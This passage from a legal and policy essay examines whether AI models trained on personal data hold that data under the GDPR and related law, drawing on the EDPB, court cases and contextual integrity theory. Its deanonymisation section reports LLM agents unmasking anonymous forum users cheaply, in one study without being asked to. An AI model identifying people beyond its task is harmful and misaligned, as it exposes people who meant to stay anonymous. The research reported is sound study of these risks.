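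On this view, Harrow could demand that a company correct what its chatbot says about her, but she would have no rights over the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully. But the authority insisted that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, so even it accepted that training can concern the people in the data.

There is a good practical case for the authority's position. A small firm that downloads an open model to summarise invoices does not know what the weights contain about Harrow, and could not give her a useful answer if she asked. Any harm to her would probably come from the model's outputs, which the paper left fully regulated.

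### Why the token argument fails

The argument about tokens would also imply that a text file can't contain information about people. A file containing "Mia Müller has lied" is also a row of numbers, each standing for a character, and no single character is about Mia Müller. The information is in how the numbers are arranged. Similarly, if a model holds information about someone, it is in many weights taken together, so looking at tokens one by one will not reveal it.

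Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that whether information is personal data does not depend on its format. They compare training to making a ZIP file, which shrinks data but keeps the essential details. The comparison is imperfect because all the original data can be recovered from a ZIP file but not from a model. The Hamburg authority had made a similar point about encryption, noting that no key restores a model's complete training data. But a model can contain information about Harrow without containing all of its training data.

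The authority also read the case law narrowly. A "targeted" association sounds like a link through purpose, which is only one of the three links in *Nowak*. If a model reliably completes "Ines Harrow has" with "epilepsy", the information is linked to her through its content, whatever purpose the weights serve.

Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, points out that a chatbot's users can obtain personal training data with little effort, using a prompt as simple as "Who is…". She considers it highly likely or even certain that someone can identify at least some people from a publicly available general model, since researchers keep successfully attacking such models. This shows that the authority's general conclusion was wrong, but not that anyone is likely to find Harrow.

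Some in the industry still defended the Hamburg view a year later. BVDW (2025), a German association of digital businesses, wrote that outputs are mathematical approximations and not exact reproductions of training data. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which models reproduced most of a novel. Bitkom (2025), another German industry association, took the more defensible position that developers should have to show that direct extraction is very unlikely.

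### Did the authority abandon its view?

According to Pesch, the head of the Hamburg authority gave up this view "on the spot" at the Cologne hearing about Meta on 22 May 2025. She again relies on the account of the two people she interviewed. The official minutes record that he made a statement but not what he said.

The authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes the hearing without mentioning a retraction, so the account of a retraction in court depends on Pesch's witnesses. But the report does confirm that the authority has changed its position. An EDPB opinion has replaced the 2024 Hamburg paper's contribution to the debate, it explains, and the authority now applies that opinion instead.

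HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice published five days after the hearing, warned users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models. In a 2024 paper, the authority had written that training removes references to specific individuals. It has kept that paper's idea of concentrating its checks on the safeguards in the whole AI system rather than on the model alone.

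### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 replaced the Hamburg paper, and the Cologne court also relied on it. In it, the EDPB rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and its mathematical form does not change its legal status.

A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

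- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people not meant to have the model, is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document its case. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. A developer that cannot show that its measures worked may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

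The EDPB adds that models designed to provide personal data from their training can never be anonymous. Its examples are a model that imitates a particular person's voice and any model designed to reply with such data when asked about a specific person. The EDPB may have had specialised tools in mind, but the description seems to fit a chat assistant whose developer wants it to answer questions about the German chancellor. If so, the claim about product is false of such a model as a whole, even if the model has learned nothing about Harrow.

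The test also affects what happens after unlawful training. If a model retains personal data, a company that adopts it should check whether the developer broke the law, for example by looking for a ruling against the developer. The Hamburg authority objects in its annual report that this is hardly possible for large language models, because their training data comes from all over the internet. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The developer may still face a penalty for the training, but it keeps the model.

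### Personal data for one holder and not for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU decided *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P), which concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. The Board had replaced the commenters' names with codes that only it could match to the names. The Court held that such coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It can be personal for the Board, which has the key, and anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

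The Board still lost on its duty to inform people. It had not told them that Deloitte might receive their comments, and it argued that it didn't need to if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The Court held that the duty applied when the Board collected the comments, which were personal data for the Board at that time. A developer in the same position could not excuse a failure to inform people by pointing out that its customers won't be able to identify them.

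### Two ways to be anonymous

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, turn this case law into a general method. Data is anonymous if the answer to either of these questions is no:

- Does the information relate to a person, through its content, purpose or effect?
- Is that person identified, or could the holder identify them by means reasonably likely to be used?

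Developers who say that a model holds only patterns are arguing that its weights do not relate to anyone. A company makes an independent argument when it says it could never identify the person a memorised sentence is about.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further assessment.

| Criterion | When data meets it | How it applies to weights |
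|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of attributes relates to a single person | Usually easy to meet, since weights are not divided into records |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other information about the same person | Aimed mainly at data with separate records |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | The important test for models |

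An inference is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data being tested, rather than on general knowledge or facts about the wider population. To check whether it depends on the data, the EDPB suggests comparing the inference made with the person's records to one made without them.

This is close to Feldman's definition of memorisation. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that differential privacy rests on the same comparison. But the EDPB's comparison removes everything known to be about the person. If forty websites repeat Harrow's diagnosis, it removes all forty pages together, a case that differential privacy for single documents does not cover.

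The comparison also separates recall from guessing. If a model guesses from Harrow's emails that she has a neurological condition, the guess is personal data about her. It does not make the weights personal data, because a model trained without her data would make the same guess. The EDPB gives a similar example of a bank that learns from old loans which customers tend to default and applies this to a new applicant.

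If the comparison isn't possible, the EDPB lets a developer show instead that an inference could have come from general knowledge. This would be easy to show for a guess about a person's gender based on their first name, but very hard for a named woman's diagnosis.

In its draft, the EDPB warns against relying on a holder's "lack of motivation" to identify people, since motives change and people also identify others by accident or under outside pressure. So a developer's lack of interest in finding Harrow does not help it when regulators assess its model. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification easier, which weakens the Hamburg argument about disproportionate effort.

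Another of the EDPB's examples gives developers some support. Someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff but is reliably right about only one employee, and can't tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as successful identification. A stranger who gets the answer "epilepsy" for Harrow from a model that also invents illnesses could be in a similar position. But if the model gives that answer for Harrow every time and varied answers for other names, the stranger has good reason to believe it.

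### What a failed attack proves

Brännvall and colleagues, researchers at a Swedish state institute, criticise the draft for asking developers to test anonymity without explaining how good a test has to be. They imagine a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, it would flag about one even if the model leaked nothing, so a few real leaks would be hard to tell from false alarms. The developer could then report no significant leakage even though the model exposed several people's data.

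The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, but most tests get their accuracy by averaging over many records. If Harrow asks about her own data after a model's release, she can learn little from the average. The developer also can't repeat the comparison for her if it has deleted the training data by then.

Brännvall and colleagues propose that developers first try each test on cases where the answer is known, and then report the smallest leak it can detect. Makers of medical tests already have to do this. The proposal seems reasonable, since a developer could otherwise pass by choosing a weak attack.

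### One open model in different hands

Suppose Harrow writes on a second website under a nickname, and a model has memorised that the user with this nickname had her first seizure at nineteen. Only the website's operator knows whose nickname it is. The developer then publishes the weights for anyone to download. For simplicity, suppose the model retains nothing about anyone else.

| Holder | Could it identify Harrow? | Are the weights personal data for it? |
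|---|---|---|
| The website's operator | Yes, from its list of users | Yes |
| A translation firm with a copy on its own closed servers | No, unless the law gives it a way to get the list | Probably not |
| The developer | Not by itself, but it has given the weights to everyone, including the operator | Yes, indirectly |

The developer's position follows from a rule that the EDPB takes from *EDPS v SRB*. If a holder is likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the person it concerns, the data becomes personal for the holder too. The rule would also apply to the translation firm if it planned to share its copy. A licence that forbids users to identify anyone would help only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one.

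The result might be different if the developer kept the weights and sold access to an online service instead. The Swiss law firm VISCHER argued in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the outputs. The provider of an online service can limit both, and can withdraw the service if something goes wrong. Once weights are public, people can copy and examine them without limit, and nobody can recall them.

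Real general models retain facts about many people. Under the draft guidelines, a dataset is not anonymous if anyone in it is identifiable, and the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. Nobody can separate the weights that hold facts about the chancellor from the rest, so the translation firm would be holding personal data even if it only ever translated machine manuals. Fine-tuning the model on those manuals would not make it anonymous either, as *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) argues.

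If a model is personal data because it retains information about the chancellor, that doesn't make it information about Harrow. Where it does retain something about Harrow, *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that there may be no separate record to find, correct or erase. Pesch adds that removing one person's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract, so filtering its outputs may sometimes be the better remedy.

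### California's definition and the FTC's deletion orders

Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (August 2024) suggested that the Hamburg paper might lead Europe and America to take different approaches. A month later, California took the opposite view from Hamburg when it enacted AB 1008. The law amended the state's consumer privacy act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

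A business in California therefore can't escape the act by pointing out that a diagnosis is spread across billions of weights. The act's wording also requires only that a system be capable of outputting the information, however unlikely that is. But the act excludes much publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes a consumer has lawfully made public. If Harrow's forum was open to everyone, her post may fall outside the act, along with anything a model retains from it. Her hospital file would not be public in this sense. The GDPR has no general exclusion for public information.

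The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models without deciding what the models contain. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The FTC said the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that a diet app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The order against Cambridge Analytica had a similar clause.

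The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, so it did not need to show that anyone could recover a face or a child's weight from these models. Under the EDPB's approach, by contrast, a developer may keep using a model built from unlawfully processed data if the model is anonymous. The American orders therefore don't support the idea that a model is information about people, but they show that people's complaints about training need not depend on that idea. They are limited precedents because both companies settled and neither case was about a general model.

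### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Two copyright judgments from November 2025 dealt with what a model contains, and they reached opposite results.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced largely intact in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset. The Munich Regional Court held on 11 November that the models contained the lyrics and that this amounted to copying, even if the lyrics were held only as probabilities. It found the lyrics too long and complex to have been produced by chance. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining allows copying for analysis, but not keeping the works in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal.

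In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court in London rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. It held that a model could be an "article" under copyright law even though it isn't a physical object, but that it could not be an infringing copy if it had never stored or reproduced the works. In December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point to the Court of Appeal.

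English and German copyright law differ, but much of the contrast between the two rulings comes from the facts. The Munich judges had lyrics that a model could reproduce, while the London judge had evidence that the weights contained no copies of Getty's photographs. Both rulings are compatible with the EDPB's view that one has to examine each model individually.

The Munich court's reasoning about probabilities is a useful answer to the Hamburg paper, because the court rejected almost the same argument about format. The London result helps developers less under privacy law, because copyright protects expression, while personal data can be a bare fact. For example, a model could retain the fact that Harrow has epilepsy without retaining any sentence of her post.

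## Does later use against particular people change what training was for?

Someone can use a general model on Ines Harrow even if its weights hold nothing about her. An employer might ask it what her emails suggest about her health, or a stranger might ask it who wrote an anonymous post. So the claim about use, that neither the training data nor the model serves to act on particular people, is plainly false as a description of what customers do with general models. Developers can still defend the narrower claim that later uses are the customers' doing and don't change what training was for.

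### Answers about named people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had done none of this, but the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, according to its *AI hallucinations* (2025).

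The complaint relies on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. noyb argues that a notice telling users to check important information does not excuse a company from this rule. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said that it could block the date on certain prompts but could not correct it.

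It is unclear whether Holmen's own data contributed to the answer. The true details may have come from web pages about him, or the model may have guessed them, and nobody has compared it with a model trained without those pages. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT said a former court reporter had committed crimes he had written about. The training data probably did contribute in that case, because it would have linked his name to the crimes.

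ChatGPT made a damaging statement about a man named Holmen because OpenAI had built a product that answers questions about people. By the time noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT searched the web when someone asked about a person, and it had stopped repeating the statement. Web search makes such answers more accurate, but it also makes ChatGPT better at finding people.

### Traits and identities

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer a writer's location, job and income from ordinary online text. In 2026 several teams tried to identify the writer by name.

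In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and links. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can take steps such as searching the web on its own. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

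The team also tested the reverse problem of finding a known person's forum account among about 89,000 candidates. One model extracted biographical details from the posts, a similarity search picked the 100 closest accounts, and other models chose one of them or declined to guess. When the researchers set the method so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found the accounts of 45.1% of 987 people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique.

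These people had linked their accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to find than someone who wants to stay hidden. But the risk grows with how much a person writes. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, the method matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The cost of doing so used to protect people whom nobody had a strong reason to investigate, but it has fallen.

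These systems can identify people even when their users aren't trying to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised set of records and a second source with overlapping details. When asked for an ordinary analysis, with no mention of identification, Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An employer could therefore learn, without meaning to unmask anyone, that Harrow wrote an anonymous post.

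Lermen and colleagues found that more reasoning improved their results, so memorisation alone can't explain them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested more directly whether such results depend on training data about the person. They generated 822 interviews about work, based on public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The five best of 15 model configurations named between 47% and 48% of the people when they could search the web. Without search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28%.

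The claim about product and the claim about use both fail for the people those models could name without searching, because the models had retained enough about them to recognise a disguised description. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence, so the figures do not apply to the general population. For someone as obscure as Harrow, the bigger danger is probably a model that retained nothing about her but is good at searching.

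### Scoring, profiling and advertising

Companies can also adapt general models to assess people. An insurer might fine-tune an open model on its old claims and use it to score an applicant's risk from their emails. The model would already be able to understand emails from its original training, and would learn from the claims what to look for. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that companies rarely collect sales and loyalty data to train models, but often want to reuse it for prediction.

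Some of this is already on the market. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company whose software for personnel departments is meant to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices. Lermen and colleagues warn that companies could connect anonymous forum posts to customer profiles for advertising. If Harrow had written about her seizures under a nickname, she might start seeing adverts for epilepsy products on accounts in her real name. Cambridge Analytica needed a personality test and an app to profile Facebook users, but a general model can profile people from whatever text is available.

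### Why training might still be separate

The EDPB divides a model's life into two phases, development and deployment. Development covers everything before the model is deployed, including data collection and training, and deployment covers everything after. It asks regulators to consider the risks to people in the training data separately from the risks to people whose data the model processes later.

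The harm often comes from information that a later user gives the model. An employer that pastes Harrow's emails into a model chooses to do so and needs its own legal ground. The model would probably produce the same guess about her if the developer had left her forum post out of training. Under *Nowak*, information can relate to a person through its effect on them, but here the effect comes from the emails, not the post.

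A company that makes cameras knows that some buyers will use them to spy on their neighbours, but it doesn't make cameras for that purpose. A model has even more uses, and it would be strange if its developer shared the purposes of all its users, including insurers, novelists and stalkers.

The rules on unlawful training partly support this separation. The EDPB does not hold that unlawful training automatically makes later use unlawful. A regulator can fine the developer, restrict its processing, or order it to erase some or all of the dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. The effect on later use then depends largely on what the model retains:

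- If the developer runs a model that retains personal data, an order to delete that data also stops the developer from using it later. Even without an order, the unlawful training counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interests to run the model.
- If another company runs such a model, it should have checked how the developer trained it, and more thoroughly where the risks to people in the training data are higher.
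- If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect its operation. The GDPR still covers any personal data that users type in.

The EDPB leaves much of this to case-by-case assessment, and national law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

If using a model can be lawful even though its training was not, then unlawful use should not automatically make the training unlawful. An insurer that illegally uses a downloaded model to score people does not make the developer's earlier data collection illegal. So developers are right that a stranger's later decision can't change what they were trying to do.

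### What developers know in advance

But a developer also has its own plans for the model. The leniency towards census statistics depended on functional separation, meaning that the people who compiled the figures were separate from those who made decisions about individuals. A general model has no such separation, because the same weights can translate a machine manual and assess Harrow's health.

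The comparison with cameras is also weaker for chat assistants than for models that people download. A camera maker plays no part in taking each picture, but the developer of an online assistant usually runs the model on its own computers, decides which requests it should refuse and earns money from its use. Much of what the developer sells is help with users' own lives, such as advice about symptoms or a reply to a landlord. The developer may foresee fraud and stalking without intending them, but answering questions about particular people is part of the service.

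The EDPB takes a developer's plans for later use into account when it assesses training. It expects the developer to know something about the context in which the model will operate and to explain how this shapes the purpose of training. It matters, for example, whether the developer wants to use the model internally or sell it. Regulators may also consider whether the developer has limited harmful uses such as deepfakes, phishing and manipulation. The Cologne court, by contrast, mostly left later use out when it weighed the interests in Meta's case.

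Safeguards can reduce these harms without removing the capability. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the average rate of successful identification on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then named nobody, but its searches still turned up the person's name in 62% of the interviews. Of all the responses that withheld a name, 58% still described the person's distinguishing details, sometimes precisely enough for a reader to find that person.

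Later use by strangers does not change the purpose of training, but the uses a developer planned to sell were part of that purpose from the start. A developer that wanted patterns so it could offer advice about individual lives can't fairly say that its purpose was only to find patterns.

### Stating a purpose for a general model

France's regulator, the CNIL, similarly reasons that when a developer knows what its system will do, the purpose of training follows from the planned use. In its example, an organisation collects photos of trains with passengers on board and uses them to train an algorithm that measures how crowded the trains are. By the same logic, if the organisation wanted to recognise fare dodgers, it would be training the algorithm to act on individuals, even with the same photos and training method.

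A developer of a general model may not know during training how the model will be used, as NYU's *CNIL Publishes New Guidelines on the Development of AI Systems* explains. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the CNIL's guidance as allowing such a developer to treat development and use as separate phases. But the developer still has to state a sufficiently precise purpose, including the type of model and what it will technically be able to do. "Developing generative AI" would be too vague. The EDPB asks for similar details.

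Contributors to the CNIL's consultation described practices that complicate the division into two phases. The CNIL accepted this in its *Summary of contributions* (2024) but kept its rules for the initial training of general models, because that stage uses the most data and so creates risks for the people in that data.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), an American think tank, objected to applying purpose limitation to general AI models at all, telling the UK regulator that their possible uses are unknown by definition. This is true of particular uses, since no developer can foresee that an employer will ask about Harrow. But developers do know the main kinds of use, because they advertise them.

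A more serious problem with the French approach is that a list of capabilities may restrict very little. "Answering questions and analysing documents" covers both summarising a contract and guessing a job applicant's illness. The approach also oddly requires the organisation with the train photos to justify its training by one planned use, while a developer whose model could do almost anything can treat training and use more separately.

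### Purpose limitation for models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose limiting what people may do with a finished model. They imagine a hospital research group that trains a model to detect depression from voice recordings. Patients donated the recordings to help improve psychiatry, and the group anonymises both the recordings and the model. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people who call its hotline.

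The GDPR covers the insurer's assessment of each caller, but not the transfer of an anonymous model. The callers have little real choice about consenting, because the insurer can turn them away if they refuse. The patients' recordings have helped an insurer set prices for people with depression or reject them, a use the patients did not volunteer for.

Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, people could train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trained on an anonymised dataset would also have to find out why it was collected. Developers would assess the risks of possible secondary uses in advance, including unintended ones. If a model allowed high-risk uses, they would list it in a public register and would need an authority's permission to release its weights. The authority could instead require hosted access, where the developer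 runs the model and controls who may use it and for what.

Their main concern is for people outside the training data. Once the hospital's model exists, its owner can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice it can record. They think the law should control this power before anyone uses it, because individual victims can rarely prove a violation or turn down a job or an insurance policy. The proposal therefore gives limited support to the view that training concerns the people in the data, since it would be worth having even if the patients had nothing to fear.

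But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that reusing the model for insurance would betray the patients' trust, because people can reasonably expect that a model built from their data will not be used against others, even if the model no longer contains any of their own information. On this argument, the patients do have a stake in the model's later use that differential privacy would not protect.

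The rule suits the hospital's model much better than a general one. Harrow posted on her forum to support other people with epilepsy, but the same dataset contains recipes, court reports and film reviews that people wrote for other reasons. No single purpose for a general model would match all of those reasons, so a strict version of the rule would ban most models trained on web pages. A loose version would accept a purpose such as "assisting users" and restrict hardly anything. The rule could also block useful projects, such as a charity's plan to adapt the hospital's model to spot urgent calls to a debt helpline.

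Lawmakers could instead regulate the harmful use directly, for instance by forbidding insurers to infer illnesses from voices. This would be easier to apply to general models, because nobody would have to work out why millions of people wrote what they wrote. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that such rules come too late once a model is circulating freely. Their objection is strong for open models, whose weights nobody can recall, but weaker for a service that its developer can monitor. They say in a notice on a University of Oxford website that they will explore how to connect their scheme to the AI Act's database of models.

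### Research, open release and personalisation

How well the claim about use holds depends on what the developer does with the model. Suppose that three organisations train models that learn partly from Harrow's descriptions of her seizures:

| | A university keeps its model for aggregate research | A company releases its weights openly | A company trains on users' chats and also personalises its service with them |
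|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on later use? | The university | Anyone with a copy | The company and its users |
| Can the developer prevent use against individuals? | Yes | Hardly, after release | Yes, but some of this use is part of its service |
| Is the claim about use true? | Yes, while the separation lasts | Perhaps of the company, but not of the model | Not of the chats |

The university might use its model to estimate how often people report side effects from epilepsy drugs, and publish only the totals. This is close to a census, and the claim about use would be true. It would become false if the university later sold the model to an insurer that wanted to assess applicants with it. This is why Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the original purpose to remain binding.

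A company that releases its model's weights may never use the model against anyone, but it has chosen to give up its ability to stop others from doing so. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models, and Wen and Li warn that a provider's safeguards may no longer work when other people run such a model independently. Whether the company could still call its training statistical would depend on the law, since the UK definition counts only the controller's own use of the result and the EU wording has no such limit.

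In the third case, Harrow tells a chat assistant about her seizures. The company adds the conversation to the training data for its next model, and also uses it to tailor the answers she gets or choose the adverts she sees. The company can't say it uses her words only to learn general patterns, because it also uses them to decide how to treat her.

The EDPB suggests asking whether users knew they were supplying information so that a model could adapt to them, and whether the processing changes the service only for them or for everyone. Harrow may be glad that the assistant remembers her epilepsy when she asks about a new medicine. She can also see it happening, but she may have no idea that the company is training a general model on the conversation, so the impersonal use could be the one she least expects. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment about Meta in which the Court of Justice of the EU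 doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests, partly because users could not reasonably expect such extensive processing of their data.

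## Does training break the norms under which people shared their information?

Ines Harrow could object to training even if nobody used a model against her. She told her story to other people with epilepsy, and a company copied it to build software. The best-known theory of why that might violate her privacy is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has developed since 2004.

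### What makes a flow of information appropriate

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Older theories of privacy had trouble with this, because someone who walks past a camera or posts on an open website doesn't seem to be keeping anything secret. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divides society into spheres with their own principles of justice. She argued that information comes with the norms of the setting in which people share it, and that anyone who gathers it or passes it on has to respect those norms. In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, she denies that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. She thinks people care most that this information "flows appropriately".

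Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a school grade;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidentiality, a sale or a legal duty.

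Changing one parameter can break a norm even if the others stay the same. Nissenbaum imagines the US Census Bureau giving its raw data to the immigration authorities. The people and their answers are the same, but the recipient is new, and she would presume that this violates their privacy.

The five parameters don't include the recipient's purpose. The subject is whoever the information describes, regardless of why the recipient wants it. A doctor who read patients' files aloud on a train to practise public speaking would be breaking their confidence even though she had no interest in any of them. Similarly, a developer that isn't looking for Harrow can still break the norms under which she wrote.

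Nissenbaum may add a sixth parameter, for how information is used. Her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to, partly because American privacy rules for health and finance often restrict what people may do with information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Even then, one would have to decide whether the norms of Harrow's forum allow training, which is a separate question from whether training is about Harrow.

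### The forum post as two flows

| | Forum members read the post | A developer trains on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harrow | Harrow |
| Sender | Harrow | The forum's server, when a crawler requests the page |
| Recipient | People with epilepsy, their families and the occasional passer-by | An AI company |
| Type of information | A personal story about an illness | The same story, used as a sample of text |
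| Transmission principle | Members tell their own stories in return and support each other | The company takes what it can reach |

The recipient and the transmission principle are both new, and Harrow agreed to neither, so training on her post looks like a violation, at least at first.

Nissenbaum's arguments challenge a defense that a developer might offer, that the company only did what any visitor to the open forum could do. She notes that ten people who each glimpse your shopping cart on a different day learn much less than one company that records its contents every time. She also points out that a video camera in a public place removes reciprocity, because people can no longer see who is watching them. Harrow can read the other members' stories and get a sense of who they are, but she can't tell which companies have copied hers.

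Information may also flow later from the model to whoever queries it. Brown and colleagues describe a person who put their name, address and phone number on the software site GitHub as contact details. Researchers later extracted this information from a language model. A visitor to the GitHub page would understand that the number was for questions about the person's software, but a model can give it to someone who has never seen the page. Brown and colleagues add that people edit and delete what they post, so a model trained on an earlier version can preserve it without their consent.

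### The case for the new flow

Nissenbaum defines a flow as information passing from one party to another, so the post has flowed to the company once the company has a copy, even if no employee ever opens it. Developers can point out that no person reads the post during training, and this does affect how serious the violation is. Harrow would probably mind a curious stranger at the company reading about her seizures more than a program calculating with them.

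The developers' stronger argument is that the model may learn only general knowledge, such as how people describe seizures, so that its users receive nothing about Harrow. The experiments on memorisation suggest that this is probably what happens with most posts that appear only once. In that case, the new flow of information about her stops at the company's copy, which is a fairly minor complaint if nobody reads the copy and the company soon deletes it.

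The theory also fits poorly when companies train on data they already hold. When Meta trains on public Facebook posts, it is already a recipient of those posts, so the first four parameters may not change. Training could count as a change in the transmission principle if people gave Meta their posts on the understanding that it would show them to others. A parameter for how information is used would identify the change more directly.

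Nissenbaum does not treat every broken norm as wrong. She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because they usually reflect a compromise between many interests, but a theory that always sided with them would block useful new practices. There is therefore a second step, which compares the old flow with the new one at three levels:

1. Who gains and who loses?
2. What happens to ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and free speech?
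3. Does the new flow serve the purposes and values of the setting?

The third level is the most distinctive. The usual argument for medical confidentiality is that disclosure can embarrass patients or cause them to lose a job. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can support disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to health officials to help stop it spreading.

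Harrow's forum exists to help people live with epilepsy. A newly diagnosed man could use a model trained on thousands of such posts to learn what people often feel after a seizure. That would serve the forum's purpose, perhaps for many more people than the forum reaches. But if members know that crawlers copy everything, some may stop posting or leave out the embarrassing details that help others most. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between an epilepsy forum and a site about films.

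Under the second step, one way of training can also be acceptable and another not. The newly diagnosed man gains nothing from Harrow's name, so a developer that masks it has a better case than one that doesn't. The model's purpose also matters. Brown and colleagues mention that Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline, admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Better customer service does nothing for people in crisis, and someone afraid of where their messages will end up may not write at all. Sharing the data seems to fail at the third level even if the helpline removed every name.

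### What a few people reveal about the rest

Developers often cite two safeguards: people can opt out, and nobody links the data to names. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argued that even if consent and anonymity worked perfectly, they would not be enough to protect people when very large datasets are analyzed. They were writing about online advertising and data mining, but much of their argument also applies to general models.

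Barocas and Nissenbaum's chapter, reprinted in the collection *Book of Anonymity*, quotes someone in the data industry saying, "We don't want to know anybody's name." AI developers now say something very similar. Barocas and Nissenbaum reply that a company can decide how to treat a customer from the customer's attributes alone, so its lack of interest in names protects the customer very little. They think people value anonymity because it stops others from reaching them, for instance by knocking on their door or holding them to account, not because namelessness is valuable in itself.

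They also argue that a few people's disclosures can reveal the same information about everyone else, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". Their shorter article, *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, gives the example of the American retailer Target, which knew that some customers were pregnant because they had signed up for a baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's purchases and looked for the same pattern among other customers, who had told Target nothing. Refusing to disclose protects a person less as the group that does disclose becomes more representative.

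The same is true of Harrow if she opts out of training, since a model can learn from other people's posts how epilepsy shows up in someone's writing. This means no single post matters much, which a developer could take as good news. But it also means that the people who posted have exposed people who never wrote anything online. An opt-out can't protect those people, because they have no posts to remove.

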